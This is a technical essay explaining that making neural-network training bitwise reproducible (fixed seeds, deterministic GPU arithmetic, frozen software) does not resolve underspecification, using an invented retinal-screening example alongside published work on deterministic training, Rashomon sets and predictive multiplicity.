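# Why bitwise-reproducible training does not remove underspecification

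## Two questions about a training run

Reproducible training means training a machine-learning model so that a second run gives exactly the same model as the first. Engineers who need to debug or audit a model want this because, by default, training software often gives a slightly different model each time, even from the same data and code. A training problem is underspecified when many different models fit the data and the stated goal of training about equally well, but may behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. Both subjects tend to come up when someone trains a model twice and the results disagree.

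Suppose a hospital group uses a neural network to score photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the eye. The team moves to new servers and retrains the model with the same data and code. The new model does as well as the old one on the usual test photographs, but it flags different patients at a clinic that has just bought a different type of camera. The team finds that every run starts from random numbers, and that its graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic) do not always add numbers in the same order. So it fixes all the random numbers, freezes the software versions, trains on only one type of GPU and switches on the software's deterministic mode. It then trains the model twice more, and the two files match bit for bit. The team writes in its log that the model's behaviour at the new clinic is now settled.

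The case is invented, and the last line of its log is doubtful, but engineers have done each part of the work it describes. In his NVIDIA conference talk *Determinism in Deep Learning*, Riach (2019) described how he made an object-detection model for self-driving cars train deterministically, mainly for auditing and traceability in safety-critical applications. The camera comes from a Google experiment in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, in which D'Amour and Heller (2021) took retinal-image models that differed only in their random numbers and tested them on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data.

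### How training turns data into weights

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a photograph as a list of pixel values, the network multiplies and adds those values with the weights in layer after layer, then outputs a score. The architecture is the number of layers, their kinds, and how they connect. It is fixed and determines which functions the network can compute, and the weights select one of them.

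Training begins with weights that carry no information about retinas. The software draws them at random, often, as *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes, from a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the number of connections into the layer. Then a loop starts. The software shuffles the training photographs, takes a small batch of them (128, say), runs the batch through the network and compares the scores with the correct labels. The comparison gives a loss, a number that grows as the scores get worse. From the loss the software computes a gradient, which tells for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and it moves every weight a small step the other way:

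$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla \ell_{B_t}(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch, $\ell_{B_t}$ is the average loss on that batch, and $\eta$ is the step size. One pass through all the photographs is an epoch, and a run may take a hundred epochs or more. Many teams add more randomness by flipping or cropping the pictures at random (data augmentation), or by setting some randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero at each step (dropout).

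All these steps serve an objective. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write it in the usual form, as the average loss over the training data plus a penalty that favors some functions over others. That formula includes the training data but nothing about the new clinic's camera.

Before training, the team also sets aside some of its photographs at random, and after training it runs the model on them. This is the held-out test. Because these photographs come from the same source as the training ones, a good result supports the forecast that the model will do about as well, on average, on further photographs from that source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a contract about aggregate performance on future data from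 the same distribution. The contract does not cover photographs from other sources, or which individual patients the model gets wrong.

### Training as a function

The whole procedure fits in one line:

$$w = T(D, A, L, s, e)$$

The *training pipeline* consists of the training data $D$, the architecture $A$, the objective $L$, the seed $s$, the computing environment $e$, and the rest of the recipe $T$. The environment $e$ covers the type and number of chips and the versions and settings of the software. $T$ includes choices such as the step size and the number of epochs, which the team holds constant. Training produces weights $w$, which define a model $f_w$. The model gives an output $f_w(x)$ for any input $x$, whether or not $x$ resembles the training data.

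A computer's random numbers usually come from a generator, a fixed procedure that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, and hence the same initial weights, shuffles and flips. According to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022), this holds only if all other environmental factors stay the same, which is why the formula includes $e$ separately. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation of the widely used training framework PyTorch, warns that a processor and a GPU may give different results from identical seeds. Real programs often set several seeds, one for each library that draws random numbers, and $s$ covers them all.

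Researchers differ on what this function treats as an input and what it treats as chance. Bouthillier and colleagues make the outcome of training a random variable. Their function takes data and settings, plus a separate term, $\xi$, for everything that varies by chance, including the initial weights and the order of the examples. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, wanted an auditor to be able to check which data a developer had really used. They therefore put the seeds among the declared settings, along with details of hardware and software where possible, leaving hardware noise as the only random term. To make a run exactly repeatable, an engineer moves items out of the noise and into the list of inputs until no noise is left, but each of those inputs could still have had a different value.

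### What "the runs differ" can mean

When the hospital's two models disagreed, the team could have asked either of two things.

The repetition question is whether the team can obtain the same weights again, meaning that $T$ returns the same $w$ every time it is given the same five inputs. The team can answer this by comparing the weight files from two runs, without evaluating the model on any eye photographs.

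The other question, about specification, is whether the data, the architecture and the objective determine what the model does on inputs unlike the training data. It concerns $f_w(x)$ where $x$ is, for instance, a photograph from the new camera, and where $s$ and $e$ may take any values the team would have accepted. Nobody at the hospital chose the seed for its effect on that camera, so a seed of 17 could as well have been 18. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that the training objective by definition leaves performance outside the training domain underspecified, because it measures error only on data from that domain.

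The specification question can have a different answer for each input, and the answer comes in degrees. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) offers a way to put a number on part of it. Hold the data fixed, let the seed vary, and take the variance of the prediction at one input $x$:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \operatorname{Var}_s\!\left[\, f_{T(D,A,L,s,e)}(x) \,\right]$$

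If $\sigma^2(x)$ is near zero, the seed hardly matters for that input. But for one photograph from the new camera, 60 of a hundred models trained with different seeds might flag the patient and 40 might not. The team fixes the seed at 17, and the model from that seed happens to flag the patient. It retrains a hundred times with seed 17 and gets a hundred flags, but the split among the hundred seeds is still 60 to 40.

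Both questions show up as variation between runs because models from different runs behave differently only if two conditions hold. Something must differ from one run to the next, whether a random draw or rounding error (the small inaccuracy introduced when a computer shortens a number to fit its storage), and training must be able to end at more than one solution.

A thousand well-spread points have exactly one best least-squares line, and a fit run to convergence finds it from any starting point, give or take the last few digits. Two such runs may fail a bit-for-bit comparison and still agree, for practical purposes, on predictions far outside the range of the data. The hospital's repaired pipeline is the reverse case. Its runs match perfectly because nothing differs between them, and the match doesn't show how many other models would have fitted the photographs just as well. An engineer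 who knows only that two runs agree cannot tell whether the data allow one best model or many equally good ones.

Agreement across seeds would not prove the model right, either. Suppose doctors at the old clinics had drawn a small mark on most photographs of diseased eyes. Models from every seed might learn to rely on the mark and then fail together at the new clinic. In that case the data would have determined the models' behaviour, but led them to rely on the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification by checking whether identically trained models share the defect or behave differently from one another.

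### Terms

*Deterministic training* gives the same weights every time on the same machine and software, so if the hospital's server repeats Monday's run on Tuesday, it produces the same weight file. *Bitwise-reproducible training* gives weights identical in every bit to anyone who repeats the run from the same declared configuration. In its strict form, this holds across different hardware too, so an outside auditor with another make of GPU gets the same file as the hospital.

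Sources define "reproducible" differently. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* calls training "reproducible" if runs with the same seed, data and hardware agree bit for bit, and warns that a different GPU model or library version can still change the result. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained so that outsiders could check any step of the run on their own machines, and reserves "bitwise reproducibility" for agreement across hardware. This stricter form is much harder to build, but it adds little on the specification question, since it removes $e$ as a source of difference and leaves $D$, $A$, $L$ and the free choice of $s$ as they were.

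An *identical rerun* is a repeat that ends with exactly the same weights. Riach trained a small debugging model twice with all his fixes in place, and both runs printed the same sum of weights to the last digit. A matching sum is strong evidence of an identical rerun, but only comparing all the weights proves it.

*Sibling models* are trained with the same data, architecture and objective, and differ only in choices that no requirement mentions. The hospital's models from seeds 17 and 18 are siblings. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) describes the usual situation in practice, where a practitioner has trained several siblings but can deploy only one.

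A training pipeline without a seed can still be underspecified. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, built a heart-rhythm classifier whose initial weights are computed from fixed patterns such as cosine waves, and whose batches are ordered by a formula based on the golden ratio. He correctly points out that fixing a seed makes the randomness repeatable but does not remove the dependence on the seed. His pipeline has no seed, but he had four families of patterns to choose from and tried eleven seed-free ways of ordering the batches. A different choice could have given a different model, and a heart clinic's requirements don't specify which patterns or ordering to use.

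The *training distribution* is the source of both the training data and the ordinary held-out data, which here are photographs of the hospital's usual patients from its old cameras. An *off-distribution input* is one that this source rarely or never produces, such as a photograph from the new camera. A *stress test* uses inputs chosen to probe behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't cover, such as a few hundred labelled photographs from the new camera. *Underspecification* means that models that do about equally well on the training distribution (the near-optimal set) behave differently off it. For example, the models from seeds 17 and 18 score alike on the old cameras but differently on the new one. *Configuration control* is the practice of identifying and recording the version of an item that a team tested and released, and being able to recreate it exactly. The hospital does this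 by logging the seed, data checksum and software versions.

### The claim, and what would refute it

Making a training run exactly repeatable answers the repetition question but does not affect the specification question. Fixing $s$ and $e$ does not change $D$, $A$ or $L$, so every model that fitted the photographs as well as the hospital's model before the repair still fits them equally well afterward.

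An engineer might object that the seed is part of the pipeline, so the pipeline with seed 17 determines every output. In one sense that is correct, and so is the log, because $T$ returns one set of weights, and those weights give one output for any photograph. But neither the training photographs nor the objective gives a reason to trust that output over the one from seed 18.

Researchers could test the claim by training the hospital's model with twenty seeds in ordinary mode and the same twenty in deterministic mode. They would repeat each deterministic run to confirm that it produces an identical model, then stress-test all the models on the new camera. If the results vary across seeds in ordinary mode but agree in deterministic mode, with no other change to the pipeline, then deterministic mode does more than make each run repeatable, and the claim is false.

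The claim could also be true but matter little in practice. The twenty models might agree on the new camera as closely as they do on the old ones, with or without deterministic mode. The data, architecture and objective would then have determined the behaviour, at least across changes of seed, and the line in the log would be correct for a reason the team never checked.

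## Why identical training commands give different weights, and how this is prevented

The hospital's two weight files matched only after the team fixed the random numbers, froze the software versions, used only one type of GPU and switched on deterministic mode. Each step removes a different cause of variation. Skipping one can prevent a match, because a difference in the last bit of one number can grow over thousands of training steps until the weights differ throughout.

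Some causes make two runs differ on the same machine, and settings in ordinary training software prevent most of these. Others appear only when the type or number of chips changes. Getting identical weights across different hardware has so far required specially written arithmetic.

### Random draws

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues set four seeds before each run: Python's general seed, its hashing seed, and the seeds of the numerical library NumPy and the training framework TensorFlow. On one machine, these are enough to repeat the random draws for the initial weights, shuffling, dropout and data augmentation.

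It is not enough on a different chip. Donaghy and colleagues, who trained Open-1B at the company Gensyn, explain that each platform has its own generator, so one seed starts a different sequence on a processor, on an NVIDIA GPU and on an Apple GPU. Even on one GPU, thousands of parallel lanes share the work of drawing numbers, and which lane draws which number depends on how the software divides the job. Gensyn replaced these generators with a counter-based one. An ordinary generator works through its sequence step by step, but a counter-based generator computes each number directly from the seed $s$ and a position $i$:

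$$u_i = g(s, i)$$

The 5,000th number is therefore the same whether a chip computes it first, last or alongside ten thousand others.

Arithmetic can also introduce randomness. Training with low-precision numbers may use stochastic rounding, which rounds each value up or down at random, favouring the closer representable value so that the errors cancel on average. To be reproducible, such a run also needs a repeatable random number generator inside the optimiser. Donaghy and colleagues solved a stability problem that is usually fixed with stochastic rounding by instead recomputing a scaling factor from the weights at every step.

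### The order of the data

A fixed seed determines how the software shuffles the examples, but not necessarily the order in which they reach the model. Frameworks commonly use several worker processes to load and prepare data, and the workers don't always finish in the same order. Pham and colleagues warn that using more than one worker can reorder the batches even when every seed is fixed. Using a single worker, or a loader that guarantees the order, prevents this.

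The order of examples within a batch matters too. The batch's gradient is the sum of its examples' contributions, and Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* that reordering the same examples can change how that sum rounds.

On a cluster, the number of GPUs can affect the weights. Conventional loaders give every GPU its own share of the data and its own random generator, so a run on sixteen GPUs sees different batches from a run on eight. Open-1B's loader instead defines the training text as one long sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The sequence depends only on the seed and the list of data files. In a group of $R$ GPUs, GPU $r$ takes window $m$ if $m \bmod R = r$. Window 13 contains the same text whether it goes to GPU 5 in a group of eight or GPU 1 in a group of four. The loader shuffles each data source with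 a seed derived from the source's name. Python's built-in hash of a name changes from one process to the next, so the engineers used a standard cryptographic hash (SHA-256) instead.

### Addition in a different order

Two runs on one GPU with the same seeds and the same data order will often still end with different weights. The cause is rounding. The common 32-bit number format stores about seven significant decimal digits, and around $10^8$ the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Add 0.1 to $10^8$ and the result rounds back to $10^8$. Writing $\oplus$ for addition followed by rounding:

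$$(10^8 \oplus -10^8) \oplus 0.1 = 0.1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 10^8 \oplus (-10^8 \oplus 0.1) = 0$$

On the left, the large numbers cancel before the small one is added, while on the right the small number is rounded away first. Each addition follows the format's rounding rules, so neither answer is a malfunction. In a real network the numbers are usually closer in size, and the results differ in the last digit or two.

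Nearly every number in a network's computation is a sum of many products. A GPU splits such a sum among many threads and combines their partial results. Some kernels (GPU programs) combine them with an atomic add, an instruction that lets many threads add into one memory cell without losing any contribution. The hardware does not guarantee the order of these additions, so the rounding can change between two runs of the same command.

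The kernel may also change. NVIDIA's neural-network library, cuDNN, has several methods for operations such as convolution. By default, frameworks time these methods when a run first needs the operation, then keep the fastest. If two are about equally fast, timing noise determines which one is kept. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, repeated a similar search on a single GPU and got a different result for one of nine matrix shapes. Across three types of GPU, the search gave the same result for only three of the nine.

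Fixing both the method and the order of addition in advance prevents these differences. The TensorFlow version that Pham and colleagues used had a setting that limited the search to deterministic cuDNN methods. For operations with no deterministic GPU version, they suggested waiting for all parallel work to finish and then adding the results on a single processor thread, which is slow.

Fixing the order of additions does not have to make a sum slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) represents a sum as a tree in which each addition joins two branches. Adding $n$ numbers takes $n-1$ additions whatever the shape of the tree, but the longest chain of additions that must wait for one another limits the speed. That chain ranges from $n-1$ additions, when the numbers are added one after another, down to $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ for a balanced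 tree. For 1,024 numbers, the chain is 1,023 additions long in the first case and 10 in the second. In theory, a compiler can use the same balanced tree every time without losing any parallelism. When the group built this into the compiler for Triton, a language for GPU kernels, 19 of 27 test kernels ran within 10% of the speed they had with the order left free.

*RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), a software library from Microsoft Research, uses the opposite approach. By default, it adds the numbers in each sum strictly one after another and runs many sums in parallel. Some layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, need 802,816 separate sums for a single picture, while an NVIDIA A100 GPU has 6,912 cores, so each core can compute whole sums by itself and still stay busy. The library also offers pairwise addition, under a different name, for cases with too few sums to keep the cores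 busy.

An accumulator wide enough to hold every partial sum exactly also makes the order of addition irrelevant, because the result is rounded only once, at the end. For 64-bit numbers, the accumulator needs 2,098 bits, and Yang and colleagues estimate that such methods take several times as much work as ordinary summation.

### Rounding rules that differ between chips

Even with the order fixed, two makes of chip can round the same operation differently. Many chips can compute $a \times b + c$ as a fused multiply-add, which rounds once at the end instead of after the multiplication and again after the addition. In arithmetic with three significant digits, $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$ comes to 0.01 in separate steps, because the product 5.6088 is first rounded to 5.61. The fused version gives 0.0088. Compilers use the fused form where it suits the chip, so the same program can round differently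 on two machines.

Any rule about fusion works if it is applied consistently. Open-1B's library turns fusion off everywhere, while RepDL lets the compiler fuse because the fused form is faster and more accurate. Either choice can make runs agree within its own library, but runs from the two libraries should not be expected to match each other.

Division can also give different results on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues found that a processor divides by a whole number and rounds correctly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, and the two answers can differ in the last bit unless the divisor is a power of two. They therefore wrote every average in the training loop as a multiplication by a precomputed reciprocal. Logarithms and exponentials vary too, because mathematical libraries approximate them in different ways. RepDL uses correct rounding for these, returning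 the representable number that the exact answer would round to. Only one number meets that definition, so every chip returns the same result.

Results from tensor cores, the matrix units on modern NVIDIA GPUs, are harder to reproduce because NVIDIA does not document how they round internally and their behaviour changes between generations. Cooper and colleagues used the GPU's ordinary cores instead, which follow the published standard. In their tests, matrix multiplications then matched bit for bit on three generations of GPU.

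Chips also differ in how they handle numbers extremely close to zero, those smaller in magnitude than about $10^{-38}$ in the 32-bit format. These *subnormal* numbers are stored with reduced precision and are slow to compute with. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. Apple's GPUs cannot keep them, so Gensyn's library sets them to zero on every chip.

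### Sums across GPUs

In a large run, each GPU computes a gradient from its own part of the batch, and the cluster adds these gradients. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, chooses the order of addition based on the number of GPUs and how they are connected. Donaghy and colleagues compared a sum computed by NCCL with the same sum on a single device and found a relative difference of about $10^{-11}$, which is tiny but fails a bitwise test.

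They replaced it with two procedures. Inside a machine, each GPU takes charge of one part of the gradient. The others send it their pieces of that part, which involves copying but no arithmetic, and it then adds the pieces in a fixed order. Between machines, the gradients add up in pairs, and then pairs of pairs. With four machines the sum is

$$(g_0 \oplus g_1) \oplus (g_2 \oplus g_3)$$

An auditor with a single GPU can replay a training step by adding numbers in the same groups as the original cluster, so the replay procedure requires the number of machines in that cluster and the number of GPUs in each. The pairwise sum took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's on two machines and 3.54 times as long on six. The slowdown was larger on six machines because that number is not a power of two and the leftover machines need extra steps.

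### Software versions and deterministic mode

A new library version can bring new kernels, a different order of addition or different compiler choices. Upgrading does not eliminate variation between runs. Pham and colleagues tried eleven combinations of TensorFlow and NVIDIA's libraries, and runs with identical seeds varied under all of them.

The remedy is to record and freeze the software versions, usually in a container. The GPU driver normally sits outside the container, and Yang and colleagues note that the driver sometimes translates a kernel into machine code only when the program loads. A driver update can then change the weights even if the training software stays the same.

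Deterministic modes in training frameworks combine many of the remedies for variation on the same machine. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's mode uses deterministic versions of operations, stops with an error where none exists, and guarantees its results only for one release on one platform. It is better for a run to stop than to vary unnoticed. Intel's mathematical library, oneMKL, also repeats its results bit for bit only while the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same.

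The hospital can therefore expect the same weights only if it retrains with the same PyTorch release and type of GPU. An upgrade next spring could change the weights file without anyone having made a mistake.

### What the early measurements found

For several years, many practitioners assumed that fixing the seeds was enough to make training reproducible. Pham and colleagues surveyed 901 researchers and practitioners, and 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware could also add variation. To measure this variation, they trained each of six image classifiers sixteen times under each of two conditions. In the unseeded runs, everything could vary. In the fixed-seed runs, the random choices stayed the same, so any difference came from parallel data loading, autotuning and rounding. The table gives the largest gap in test accuracy they found between the best and worst of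 sixteen runs, in percentage points.

| Network | Number of weights | Unseeded runs | Fixed-seed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 69,362 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36,536,884 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

For the three larger networks, fixing the seeds made little difference to the gap between the best and worst of sixteen runs. That gap is a noisy measure, so it doesn't show that fixed seeds made ResNet38 worse. A statistical test found a significant difference in variance only for LeNet5. Four of the sixteen unseeded LeNet5 runs scored below 20%, which Pham and colleagues traced to unlucky initial weights, and no fixed-seed run failed like that. A seed that gave one of those bad starts would presumably have made all sixteen runs fail.

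Accuracy on a single class of images varied much more. Among the fixed-seed WideResNet runs, one model recognised 90.5% of the camels and another 38.1%. The test set had only 21 camels, so the first model got 19 right and the second got 8.

Zhuang and colleagues (2022) separated the causes by training sets of models in which the random choices, the computation (rounding and scheduling), both or neither could vary. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, ten times per setting on the 100-class CIFAR-100 picture set, using an NVIDIA V100 GPU. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 points when both could vary, 0.14 when only the random choices could, and 0.28 when only the computation could. The effects evidently do not add up, so removing one cause does not remove its share of the variation. They advised controlling every source or none. Random choices generally made the models disagree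 more often about individual pictures, but rounding and scheduling alone also caused considerable disagreement.

Zhuang and colleagues reported that determinism at the time added an overhead of up to 746% to ordinary training, though the figure varied a great deal with the network and the GPU. Google's TPUs were an exception because they were designed to compute deterministically.

### Training that agrees across hardware

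RepDL and Open-1B both aim at the strict form of bitwise reproducibility, in which different hardware gives the same weights. RepDL provides replacements for PyTorch's operations under similar names, such as `repdl.nn.conv2d`. It works only with 32-bit numbers because, Xie and colleagues explain, low-precision arithmetic follows no common standard and varies between chips, particularly on tensor cores. This restriction is a serious limit for language models, whose developers commonly train in 16 bits to save time and memory. Xie and colleagues call RepDL's slowdown mild but give no measurements.

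Gensyn used these methods at larger scale to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Training on 400 billion tokens took 29.5 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs in six machines. The arithmetic library, RepOps, combines the fixed order of addition, the counter-based generator and the rounding rules. Gensyn says it gives identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. The run also used the data stream that does not depend on cluster size.

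Preventing these differences slows training substantially, by the developer's own measurements. On one machine with eight GPUs, optimised PyTorch processed 288,000 tokens a second and Open-1B's software processed 42,100, a factor of 6.8. On six machines the figures were about 1,136,000 and 217,500, a factor of 5.2. The gap narrowed because PyTorch became less efficient as the cluster grew, partly due to the slow network between the machines. A better network might widen the gap again.

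The comparison also isn't like for like, because the PyTorch baseline used 16-bit numbers while Open-1B did its main matrix multiplications with 8-bit integers to recover some speed. When both used 16-bit numbers, the reproducible software was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The switch to 8 bits also affected the model. After 400 billion tokens, its training loss differed from the 16-bit PyTorch version's by about 0.2. Gensyn also computed a digital fingerprint of the training state at every step so that others could check the run. With the fingerprints included, throughput on six machines fell to 169,400 tokens a second, about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch, but the weights would be reproducible without them.

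Because of the overhead and limited resources, Open-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scores lower on standard benchmarks. These figures come from one early system, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead.

### Does DeepSeek-V4 train deterministically?

Yang and colleagues write that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is deterministic "end to end". If so, DeepSeek has made determinism practical at a far larger scale than Open-1B's.

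DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), makes a somewhat narrower claim. It describes "end-to-end, bitwise batch-invariant, and deterministic kernels with minimal performance overhead" and lists training reproducibility as a design goal. The engineers wanted determinism mainly for debugging, because a repeatable run makes it easier to find the numerical cause when the loss suddenly jumps.

DeepSeek's report traces most of the variation to the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. In the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, threads had been adding gradients with atomic adds. DeepSeek instead gave each processing unit on the GPU its own buffer and summed the buffers in a fixed order. V4 also sends different tokens to different groups of weights, called experts, which can sit on different GPUs. When several GPUs wrote results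 into one buffer, the write positions depended on timing, so DeepSeek sorted the tokens beforehand and kept each GPU's data separate. One small matrix multiplication had to run in pieces, so DeepSeek saved the partial results and added them in a later kernel.

These remedies address the causes described above and make it plausible that a V4 run could repeat exactly on DeepSeek's own cluster. But in the report's section on the kernels, DeepSeek describes no test in which anyone trained twice and compared the weights, gives no figure for the overhead of deterministic training, and does not claim that other hardware would produce the same bits. The training software also rounds some gradients stochastically to halve the traffic between GPUs. An exact repeat would have to reproduce those random draws, and the description of that step doesn't mention how the software seeds them. "End to end" is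 best read as a claim about DeepSeek's kernels, which the company has explained in some detail but not demonstrated on a complete run.

DeepSeek's overhead may be "minimal" while Open-1B's is a factor of five partly because DeepSeek can write kernels for its own machines, whereas Gensyn's kernels must also give the same results on an Apple laptop.

### Serving a model whose weights no longer change

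A language model with frozen weights can still give different answers to the same question. The server groups requests from many users into batches of varying size, and the library may use a different kernel for each size, with a different order of addition. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, the resulting change in the last bits can affect which one is chosen. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab found in September 2025 that batch size caused most of the variation in supposedly deterministic answers, and got identical output from 1,000 runs of one model after rewriting the kernels. The type and number of GPUs also affect the output. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, split the same model over one, two, four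 or eight GPUs, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by more than 4%. Image generators behave similarly. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, got bit-identical pictures whenever they replayed a run exactly, but usually a different picture when they processed the same prompt and seed in a batch or on another GPU. *Detent* (2026) reports that the existing modes for making answers independent of the batch in two popular serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, take between 1.59 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

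Serving can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring rule rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with a serving program, so if its output changes with batch size or the number of GPUs, two runs of the same training command will train on different text. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by using the same tree of additions in the serving and training software, whatever the number of GPUs, so that both assigned exactly the same probabilities to each word.

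## What the training data and objective leave undecided

Fixing the seed, the order of additions and the software versions makes a training run repeatable, but it doesn't help determine which model is better. Training uses the data and the objective to rank possible models, and several often tie. The seed or some other incidental choice then determines which of the tied models the run produces.

### The near-optimal set

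Call the training distribution $P$. The risk of a model $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh example from $P$:

$$\text{risk}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the share of all future photographs from the old cameras that the model will get wrong. Nobody can compute the risk exactly, because $P$ stands for an endless supply of photographs, but the held-out test estimates it.

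Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions that the architecture can compute. D'Amour and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for those whose risk is about as low as the best. With an explicit tolerance $\epsilon$, such as half a percentage point, that becomes

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} \;:\; \text{risk}_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \text{risk}_P(g) + \epsilon \right\}$$

The near-optimal set contains the models whose loss is close to the lowest achievable. The training problem is underspecified if some of these models behave differently from each other off-distribution. Seeds, chips and rounding aren't part of this definition.

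Even a model with two weights can fit its training data equally well in many ways. Suppose it scores a dark spot on the retina from the spot's darkness in two colour channels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by computing $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. On the old cameras the two channels always have the same value, and the correct score is $2x_1$. The infinitely many pairs of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ then all have zero error. The new camera has a different filter and records a spot as $x_1 = 1.0$, $x_2 = 0.6$. The weights (2, 0) give that spot a score of 2.0, while (0, 2) give it 1.2. If the clinic refers patients who score above 1.5, it would refer this patient under the first model but not the second. More photographs from the old cameras wouldn't help choose between the models, because both would have zero error on those too.

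This definition is arguably too easy to satisfy. A large network can compute functions that handle every old photograph correctly and produce nonsense on everything else, so nearly every large network counts as underspecified, even if training never finds such a function. In the published version of the paper, from 2022, D'Amour and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. Retraining experiments, including theirs, address this narrower version because they sample only models that training returns.

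### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians studied such ties before deep learning. In 2001 Leo Breiman named the situation after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He worried that if several models fit the data equally well but implied different explanations of what produced it, an analyst couldn't tell which explanation was correct. Researchers now call the set of almost equally good models a Rashomon set. It is the same as the near-optimal set, except that researchers usually measure it on a finite dataset. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), for example, collects the models whose error on the test data lies within $\epsilon$ of a chosen reference model's.

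*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines a problem as having predictive multiplicity if competing models give different predictions for at least one person, such as a patient. Its smallest example has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, with 25 cases for each combination. Cases with exactly one of the features are positive, and the rest are negative. A linear classifier, which draws one straight boundary, can get at most three of the four groups right. Four classifiers reach that limit, each wrong on a different group. All four are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on 50 cases, and the prediction for every case depends on which classifier the analyst picks.

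Marx and colleagues also studied linear classifiers on a real dataset, the COMPAS records, which concern whether defendants reoffend. A classifier only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the people. For 44% of the people, at least one competing classifier disagreed with the best one. This share is larger because different competitors disagree with the best classifier about different people. They found these classifiers by integer programming, an optimisation method that can prove that no better solution exists, so the disagreement does not come from a training run that stopped at a poor solution.

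They allow a tolerance because the model with the lowest measured error may not perform best in use, which makes it hard to defend rejecting a competitor over a tiny difference. How large a difference counts as tiny depends on the application.

No such exact search is practical for a neural network, so *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends training many models with different seeds, settings and resampled data, and keeping the accurate ones. Resampling makes the collection broader than a set of sibling models, which share their data. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) proves that, by its measure, at most $c$ models capture all the variation in scores for one input, such as a single patient, where $c$ is the number of classes. A flag-or-don't-flag decision has two classes, so at most two models are needed, however many the set contains,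 but someone still has to find them.

Predictive multiplicity is disagreement between equally accurate models about people from the same source as the data, whereas underspecification, as used here, is disagreement about inputs from elsewhere. Models trained on one hospital's data might seldom disagree about that hospital's patients but often disagree about patients at other hospitals.

### Why held-out photographs cannot separate the tied models

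The held-out photographs come from $P$, so the test measures $\text{risk}_P(f)$, on which the models in $\mathcal{F}^*$ are tied. With 10,000 held-out photographs and an error rate of 5%, the measured error has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. A hundred times as many photographs would cut that to about 0.02. The team would then know the models' common risk more precisely but still couldn't use it to distinguish between them.

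Looking only at the photographs on which two models disagree doesn't help choose between them either. If the models make the same number of errors overall, they also make the same number on these photographs, because they are right or wrong together on all the others. When there are two possible answers, exactly one model is right on each photograph where they disagree, so each model is right on half of them.

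Suppose 1 in 10,000 photographs in the old data came from a camera like the new one. Getting all of these wrong rather than right would raise a model's risk by only 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 10,000 photographs would include about one of them. If the training distribution never produces such photographs, the difference in risk is zero.

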